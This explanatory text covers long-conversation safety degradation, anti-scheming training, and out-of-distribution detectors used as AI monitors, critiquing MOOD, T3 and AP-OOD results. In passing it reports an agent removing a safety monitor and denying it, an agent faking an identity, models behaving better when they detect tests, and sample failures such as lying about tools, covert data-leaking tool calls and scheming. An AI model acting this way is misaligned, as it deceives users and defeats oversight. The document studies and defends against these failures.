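A long conversation can also take a model outside its safety training, even if each message is ordinary. Soon after launching its Bing chatbot in February 2023, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive, or lead it to give unhelpful answers in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended.

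Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Training on long, heated conversations might have helped with both problems, though neither is simply a lack of safety examples. Two days later, Microsoft limited sessions to five turns. According to Microsoft, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a test set that matched typical use would have contained very few such long conversations.

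In August 2025, OpenAI described a more serious version of the problem in *Helping people when they need it most*. ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short, common exchanges, and parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but break its safety rules after many more messages.

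That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in a test of long, difficult conversations. This is good evidence that more training can reduce the problem. But a failure rate of up to 5% could still be serious when users are in crisis, and the result covers only conversations about mental health and similar subjects.

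### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Developers can't write a safety example for every language, format and conversation length. They can instead teach the model the reasons for the behavior they want, in the hope that it will apply those reasons to new cases. A model that has learned that fraud is wrong because it harms the victim should be less likely to treat a request for help with fraud differently because it is written in Kiswahili.

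OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* is one such method, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). It has two steps:

1. A model receives the text of the relevant safety policy and writes answers that reason about it. The team keeps the good answers, removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the result, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
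2. In reinforcement learning, a second model that can see the policy scores the answers.

Guan and colleagues reported that safe behaviour largely carried over to prompts in other languages after safety training only in English. This does not show that explaining the reasons was responsible, because the models also wrote out a chain of thought before answering, which might by itself help with unfamiliar requests. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same requests, explain the reasons to only one of them, and compare the two in unfamiliar situations.

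Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a different problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a set of principles against *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations designed to differ from the training situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

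These are large improvements, but the models often recognised that they were being tested. The team found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes safety testing before release less reliable.

A model that recognises a test may look safer or less safe than it would be in real use. In the network's agent exercise, one agent made up an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while cautioning that such "simulations" should be used responsibly.

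OpenAI has since put more emphasis on values in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A new subsection covers how models should use earlier messages and saved memories to judge what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

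The new Spec is evidence of OpenAI's aims, but not yet of how its models behave. OpenAI says it is exploring new ways to train models on these values and will publish results later. It also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

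Even when a document gives reasons, the choice of examples still matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so fail to teach what to do in difficult cases. If honesty, care and harm prevention all support the same response, a model can learn that response without learning which value should take priority when they conflict. An example in which they conflict, such as a user asking for reassurance about a symptom that could be serious, would be more useful.

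## How detectors score an input as unfamiliar

Developers can't train or test a model on every kind of request, but software may be able to recognise some unfamiliar requests as they arrive. Most such detectors calculate a single number for each input $x$, called its score $s(x)$, and compare it with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\text{treat } x \text{ as } \begin{cases} \text{in-distribution} & \text{if } s(x) \geq \gamma \\ \text{out of distribution} & \text{if } s(x) < \gamma \end{cases}$$

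A higher score means a more familiar input, though some methods reverse the sign. If the detector flags a request as unfamiliar, the system could refuse it, warn the user or pass it to a person. Detectors differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### Measuring a detector

*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Ties count as half:

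$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{in}}) > s(x_{\text{out}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x_{\text{in}}) = s(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Suppose a detector scores 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs as follows:

| Score | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 30 |
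| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 | 30 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 20 |

If inputs in the same row count as tied, the AUROC is 0.88. To flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, the detector needs a threshold of 0.8, which also flags 40 familiar ones. Its false positive rate at 95% recall is therefore 40%.

Many papers on OOD detection swap the two roles. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this FPR95, although it is a miss rate. In this example, the threshold would be 0.4 and the miss rate 50%.

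Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give a rough scale that rates an AUROC of 0.88 as "good", though they call the scale debatable. Yet half of the unfamiliar inputs go undetected at the usual threshold. They also warn that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. If only 1% of requests were unfamiliar, the same threshold would flag 545 of every 10,000 requests, and only 50 of those would be unfamiliar.

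### Confidence in a label

A classifier calculates a number $z_k$, called a *logit*, for each possible label $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of a classifier's softmax probabilities as the score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called this *maximum softmax probability* a baseline that was still hard to beat, and Li and colleagues found it highly competitive in 2025.

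The probability can be misleading on its own. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. Detection was harder when unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style.

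Softmax also discards some information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) both give the first label a probability of about 98%. The *energy score*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes their overall size into account:

$$s(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

This gives about 5.02 for the first set of logits and 10.02 for the second, so the first input looks less familiar.

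Both scores fail when an unfamiliar input has the features that the classifier associates with one of its labels. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers and found an average miss rate of over 60% for scores based on logits, including these two. The scores did little better than chance on one category of unfamiliar images, striped textures.

They found the same problem in text. BART, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on its own dataset. On two other datasets, miss rates were above 95% and 92%, compared with 95% for random guessing. One of those datasets has the same task with different sentences, so a developer might prefer the model to answer those questions.

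### Distance between representations

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called *representations*, as it computes its output. A detector can store the representations of familiar inputs and measure how far a new input's representation is from them.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes into account how the numbers usually vary together. If familiar representations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance of a representation $z$ is

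$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

and the score is $-d^2$. For a classifier, the usual version calculates a mean for each label and uses the distance to the nearest one.

Suppose the invoice sorter represents each invoice by two numbers, its length and how many items it lists. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.9, because long invoices usually list many items. Then

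$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 1.8\,z_1z_2 + z_2^2}{0.19}$$

| Invoice | $z$ | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long, with very many items | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Fairly long, with fairly few items | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second invoice is half as far from the average as the first in ordinary distance, but more than twice as far in Mahalanobis distance. Its length and number of items are each unremarkable, but they are unusual in combination.

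The method works best when familiar representations form a single cloud around each mean. If they form a ring, the mean lies in the empty middle, and an input there gets the best possible score even though nothing like it has ever occurred. A *nearest-neighbour* score avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest stored examples, often to the $k$th closest:

$$s(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

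Neither method can detect a difference that the representation leaves out. If the invoice sorter records only length and number of items, a restaurant menu that is similar to an invoice in both will look like an ordinary invoice.

### Probability of the text

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, so it can score text without any labels. *Perplexity* averages over the tokens:

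$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity largely removes the penalty that raw probability puts on long texts. If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4 whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred. Detectors treat texts with higher perplexity as less familiar.

However, an input can be highly probable and still be unfamiliar. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads, so anyone who saw all heads would suspect a different coin. Similarly, a text that repeats one common phrase may have very low perplexity even if nobody would normally write it.

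In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity as a detector on a model trained to summarise BBC articles. They gave the model articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and scored each one by the perplexity of the model's summary. The AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. They cite an earlier finding that a summariser of this kind often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like that may well have low perplexity, which would make the article look familiar.

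Perplexity did better in translation, where its average miss rate was 77%, compared with 81–86% for three older methods based on representations of the output. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence has many good summaries but fewer good translations, so uncertainty about a translation is more informative.

A *likelihood ratio* compares the text's probability under two models:

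$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{familiar}}(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

A likelihood-ratio detector compares an input's probability under two models, one trained on the familiar data and the other on something broader. Suppose a bank compares its fine-tuned copy of a model with the original. A short thank-you note has a log-probability of −20 under both, so its log-ratio is 0. A maintenance form has a log-probability of −60 under the bank's copy and −90 under the original, so its log-ratio is 30. Raw probability would make the note look more familiar, but ranking by the ratio correctly puts the form first.

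The ratio can fail on a form about a computer system the bank has never used. Most of the text would still be the bank's standard wording, which could raise the ratio enough to hide the unfamiliar part. Choosing a background model for a general-purpose assistant is also hard, because the assistant was trained on such broad data.

Li and colleagues explain why a second distribution is needed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, which $p(x)$ alone doesn't determine. A better model of familiar data can therefore be a worse detector. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model,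 with its mean far below zero, scores larger inputs as more unfamiliar and reaches about 0.92.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Developers can also train several models on the same data and check whether they agree. If $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(p)\big]}_{\text{within each model}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

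Suppose two models each give a photograph a 50% chance of being a car and a 50% chance of being a truck. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it from each model's own uncertainty, and the photograph may be blurred. If one model is instead certain it's a car and the other is certain it's a truck, the average is still 50–50, but the whole bit comes from disagreement between the models, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

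Comparing models' predictions fails to identify an unfamiliar input when all the models make the same confident mistake, and more training data can make this more likely. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data, the models would agree completely, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested a related method that keeps a range of plausible settings for a classifier's last layer. As the training set grew, the method's detection performance got worse and approached that of a single classifier.

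### What changes with a long text

A language model produces a representation for every token, so a detector has to combine hundreds or thousands of them into one score. The simplest way is to average them and calculate the Mahalanobis distance of the average. But averaging can hide an unusual token, because if one representation in a thousand is 10 units away from its usual position, the average moves by only 0.01 units.

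Averaging a text's token vectors can hide a change that affects every token. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns several directions $w_j$ from familiar texts, and gives more weight to tokens that point along each direction. If $Z$ holds a text's token representations and $\tilde Z$ holds those of the whole training set, the squared distance is

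$$d^2 = \sum_j \Big( w_j^{\top} Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top} w_j) - w_j^{\top} \tilde Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta \tilde Z^{\top} w_j) \Big)^2$$

where β controls how uneven the weights are. With β = 0, all tokens count equally and, with enough directions, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

The toy example uses a single direction $w = (1, 1)$ and β = 1. The tokens of a familiar text have values of 2 and −2 along this direction. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a value of 0, so their weighted average is 0. The training set also averages 1.93, so the squared distance from that average is about 0 for the familiar text and 3.7 for the unfamiliar one.

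The table shows results for the model that summarised BBC articles. The last column averages the miss rates on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. Deep SVDD is an older method that trains a network to place familiar inputs close together.

| Method | AUROC, CNN and *Daily Mail* | Miss rate, CNN and *Daily Mail* | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
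| Nearest neighbour | 0.54 | 99% | 61% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.69 | 92% | 40% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.76 | 74% | 28% |
| AP-OOD | 0.97 | 13% | 5% |

Every method in the table detected casual dialogues almost perfectly, so news from another publisher was a much better test. AP-OOD's advantage was far smaller in translation, where even its lowest average miss rate was 70% of the unfamiliar texts.

AP-OOD improved further when it was also trained on examples of unfamiliar text. But Hofmann and colleagues caution that results on particular datasets may not show how well a detector works in general, because most plausible unfamiliar inputs remain untested. The models in these experiments also had narrow tasks and known training sets, whereas for a large assistant it is unclear which stage of training should supply the familiar examples.

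### Features inside a model

Another approach tries to break a representation down into recognisable parts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's representations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers have found that many of these features correspond to understandable concepts. For a representation $x$, the autoencoder calculates feature strengths $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

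$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = Dz$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which keeps most features switched off. *At the Edge of Understanding* starts from the idea that an unfamiliar input should need more features, or rarer ones, and that the reconstruction should be worse. Its score combines the two:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

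Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on training data and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active in training. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of strength. A higher score means a *less* familiar input. The study also calls this an energy score, but it is unrelated to the one based on logits.

The team tested the score on their small model trained on TinyStories, for which any typo is unfamiliar. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than in clean text. The table shows how well three scores separated clean stories from stories with typos.

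| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.999 |

The score also varied with style, averaging 528 on the training stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on broad data, the scores of clean and typo-filled stories overlapped more. The team attributes the greater overlap to typos in Llama's training data.

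An input can be fairly familiar and still cause many errors. For example, typos in only 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%.

When the shift was mild (20% typos), the sparse-autoencoder and Mahalanobis scores had almost no correlation (−0.07), so the two methods ranked different texts as the least familiar. The correlation rose to 0.66 at 80% typos.

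Some internal features seem to track whether a model recognises a name. Anthropic researchers described these "known entity" features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to decline questions by default, and that features for familiar people suppressed this tendency. The model would therefore answer a question about Michael Jordan but decline one about an invented person.

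This signal can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The researchers suggest that recognising the name suppressed the model's tendency to decline to answer.

### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues argue that most of these methods measure the wrong thing, which is a more basic problem than a poor choice of formula. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether its label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

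Their clearest example is a classifier trained only on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those classes. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could separate images of those classes from images of dogs, and the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The representations of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. Training had never required the classifier to distinguish the two, because every furry animal in its training data was a cat.

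Li and colleagues ran an *oracle* test to find out how much of the problem better formulas could solve. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using representations from larger classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. No real detector has this advantage, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets. They treat the remaining error as irreducible, though a more complex classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

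A second oracle experiment showed that distance scores also include irrelevant information. When the team kept only the directions in the representation that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing them.

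Training a classifier on examples of unfamiliar objects has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained one to recognize keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third group. It correctly put bottles and cans in that group, but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. This helped it detect most kinds of new object, but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. For an assistant with a wide range of uses, that loss could outweigh the better detection.

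The dog experiment is less worrying for a general-purpose model, because its training is likely to teach it the difference between cats and dogs. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining usually improves detection. But the problem remained even in the largest image model they tested, where the oracle's error was over 5% on the hardest set. A broadly trained language model may also spread its probability over many continuations of familiar text, such as "My favourite colour is".

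### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers both error rates and AUROC. A problem counts as learnable if a single method, given enough examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result on every allowed distribution.

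Detection is provably not learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can be anything. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same input can come from either, no detector can always classify it correctly, and the best decision depends on the unfamiliar distribution, which the detector has no examples of.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 10. Familiar inputs might be spread evenly over that range, or they might come from a billion fixed points in it, with unfamiliar inputs in the gaps. A sample of a thousand familiar inputs would look much the same in both cases, but a new number that falls in one of the gaps would be familiar in the first case and unfamiliar in the second.

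Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some fixed distance τ apart. A nearest-neighbour detector can then accept anything within τ of a familiar example, since no unfamiliar input can be that close. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all familiar inputs.

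Covering the region of familiar inputs may take an enormous number of examples. Suppose each example covers a cube one-tenth as wide as the region. With two features, 100 examples could cover it, but with 20 features it would take $10^{20}$. If familiar inputs can spread over an unlimited region, no number of examples fixed in advance is always enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and common benchmarks have helpful properties such as this gap. That is plausible for photographs of digits and random noise, but less plausible for requests to an assistant, where formal Farsi shades into informal Farsi and an ordinary form into an odd one.

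### Why an imperfect signal can still help

Developers often care less about whether an input is new than about whether the model will get it wrong. For that purpose, uncertainty about the label is quite a good measure. In a test with no unfamiliar images, Hendrycks and Gimpel used a classifier's maximum softmax probability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.93 on a dataset with ten image categories and 0.87 on one with a hundred.

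Scores from OOD detectors may also help catch errors in language models, even if they're unreliable as tests of novelty. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts existing OOD detectors to find hallucinations in reasoning tasks, and reports that they work well without extra training and with only one answer per question.

A detector can also be useful without catching every unfamiliar input. At one threshold, the detector in the worked table flags half of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are unfamiliar, and the model fails on 20% of those and 2% of the rest, or 38 requests in total. The detector would flag 95 requests, including about 11 of the 38 failures if failures are equally common among flagged and unflagged requests of each kind. Someone who checked only the flagged requests would read 9.5% of the traffic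 and find 29% of the failures, about three times as many as they would find by checking the same number of requests at random.

This advantage depends on the model failing more often on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones. If it failed equally often on both, the flagged 9.5% of requests would contain only 9.5% of the failures, and the detector would be no better than checking requests at random.

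## How well detectors work on language-model conversations

Most tests of OOD detectors use image classifiers, or language models that do a single job such as summarising news. An assistant's conversations are much more varied, and developers mainly want to find the ones that went wrong. Three studies from 2026 tested how well detectors find those conversations.

### Failures kept out of training

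MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, tests guards that the team trained on data without certain known failures. If the benchmark had instead used failures that were new to commercial guards, it would soon have gone out of date, because developers would have trained their next models on it.

They held out seven kinds of failure:

- **Jailbreaks**, such as harmful requests written in a simple code.
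- **Lying about tools.** In one example, the software returns an error and the assistant says it has created the user's playlist.
- **Hidden tool calls.** A user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's profile and conversation history to someone before it answers.
- **Insecure code**, which works but leaves a hole that an attacker could use.
- **Scheming.** The assistant's private notes show that it is planning to harm the user with friendly-sounding advice.
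- **Extreme sycophancy.** One user boasts of 13 murders and receives lavish praise.
- **Controlling replies**, which push users towards actions that will hurt them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a reporter in 2023 to leave his wife, inspired this set.

The team combined each guard model's score with a score from one or two OOD detectors. These were perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations. The combined score is a weighted sum:

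$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the held-out failures did not influence the choice. They then set the threshold so that each monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set. The table shows recall for guards based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

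| Failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| *Average of these seven* | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
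| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| *Average of all eight* | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's main result is that average recall rose from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard already caught. On the seven held-out failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 38% or 39%. The gain is similar, but the monitor still misses about three in five.

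The averages also combine very uneven results. The detectors helped a lot with jailbreaks, but every monitor missed more than 90% of the tool deception and nearly all of the insecure code, both of which matter for agents. Controlling replies were easy to catch even without a detector, perhaps because they were the least unfamiliar. The team's automated judge found possible matches for them in 7.8% of the guard training conversations it checked, more than for any other failure, although the team attributes most such matches to the judge's mistakes.

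Perplexity works best when much of the text is unusual. A sycophantic reply is full of extravagant praise, so its average perplexity is high. A false statement that a playlist is ready takes up only a few words in an otherwise normal conversation, so it has little effect on the average. The Mahalanobis distance can miss failures for a different reason. The guard's representations of familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and some of the new failures fell on the same line. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard had discarded distinctions it didn't need in training, which is close to the "wrong questions" objection.

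Among the Qwen2.5 models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detector. The team claims on this basis that OOD detection helped more than using a guard model 20 times larger. The claim does not hold for the Gemma 2 models, where the smallest guard with both detectors reached 34.8% and the largest guard alone reached 40.4%. The team suspects that its largest Gemma guard was poorly trained, in which case a well-trained one would have a larger lead.

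The gain also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. At a false positive rate of 2%, adding perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance or both raised the Gemma guard's average recall from 44.1% to between 48% and 56%. At 0.5%, a rate that a busy service might well need, recall rose from 33.7% to 36.0% at best.

### More varied safety training

A developer could also train the guard on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven failures and tested them on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the failure left out was about 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard and 39% with both detectors. Recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%.

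Some of this gain comes from similarities between the sets, since a guard trained on one kind of tool deception will be better at spotting the other. To account for this, the team trained separate guards, each with one extra type of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Together, the separate guards caught 58% of scheming, which was less than the single guard trained on everything. But they caught 69% of jailbreaks, compared with 61% for the single guard. The team concludes that varied training data helps only with some failures.

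That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the comparison favours the combination. Each guard in the combination could flag 1% of safe conversations, so six of them together could flag up to 6%, while the single guard was limited to 1%. Broader training seems to have improved recall more than the OOD detectors did, although the single guard still caught only 2% of the insecure code.

### Modelling only safe prompts

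*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3, a detector trained without any examples of harm. T3 learns what safe prompts look like and treats anything sufficiently different as a possible threat, so an attacker gains no advantage from inventing a jailbreak that no classifier has seen.

The reference set has about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions for assistants. (An appendix lists a fourth source.) T3 scores a new prompt in four steps:

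1. Three language models each turn the prompt into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. T3 draws a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to contain its nearest neighbours in the reference set. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
3. T3 draws a similar ball around the new prompt, but this time the neighbours that set its size are *other prompts under test*. It records whether any reference prompts fall inside, and how many.
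4. This gives four numbers for each of the three models. T3 compares the twelve numbers with those of safe prompts and flags unlikely combinations.

The table shows the paper's false positive rates for six collections of toxic or hateful text. The paper defines this rate as the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. Perspective API is a commercial moderation service, and the other two detectors are classifiers trained on harmful examples.

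| Benchmark | T3 | Perspective API | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 75.2% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% | 22.2% | 61.7% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 81.2% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% | 91.1% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.5% | 67.4% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 40.6% | 52.1% | 82.3% |

T3 has the lowest rate on five of the six benchmarks. The paper highlights a 37-fold reduction on OffensEval relative to DuoGuard, which it calls the best baseline. But Perspective API did better than DuoGuard on all six benchmarks and better than T3 on Civil Comments.

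Most of T3's advantage comes from step 3. With only the numbers from step 2, the rate was roughly 20–35% in a separate test, compared with 1–2% for the full system. This matters because a benchmark's hateful posts tend to resemble each other, so their balls may be small and contain few reference prompts, which makes the posts look atypical. In a live service, a single hateful message might arrive among unrelated requests, and its ball would be larger and more likely to contain reference prompts. The benchmark results may therefore overstate how well T3 would work in a live service.

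### Would T3 tolerate unusual but harmless requests?

In these tests, the harmful prompts came from the benchmarks, and the safe ones came from the same kind of data T3 uses as its reference. A detector could score well by learning to tell angry social-media posts from polite instructions, without learning anything about harm. It might also flag someone who pastes in a rude but harmless post and asks what it means.

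The same problem affects T3's results in other languages. With a reference set that the paper describes as English, one version of T3 scored an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in all 14 languages of one benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harm looks alike in every language. But a detector that flagged everything in Korean would also catch toxic Korean prompts. Researchers would need to test harmless Korean prompts as well to tell the two explanations apart.

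MOOD did include a test like this, using a set of harmless Swahili conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 98.4%. T3 uses different representations and might be more tolerant, but the Swahili result shows that a detector can flag nearly all of a set of harmless, unfamiliar conversations while its false positive rate on familiar ones stays at 1%.

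The T3 paper tested over-refusal on OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake. It reports over-refusal rates of 22.2% and 25.2% for two versions of T3, 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. But the team refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts before testing it on another 1,500. The result therefore shows how well T3 can learn a new kind of harmless prompt from thousands of examples, but not how it handles a kind it has never seen.

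The OR-Bench rates also seem to be mislabeled. The test used 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The rate looks like the share of toxic prompts that T3 missed when it flagged 5% of the safe ones. Other benchmarks may have the same problem, since nearly every rate reported on MaliciousInstruct, which has 100 harmful instructions, is a whole percentage. If this reading is right, T3 still beats most of its rivals, but its 2.0% on OffensEval is a miss rate, and its false-alarm rate there is 5%.

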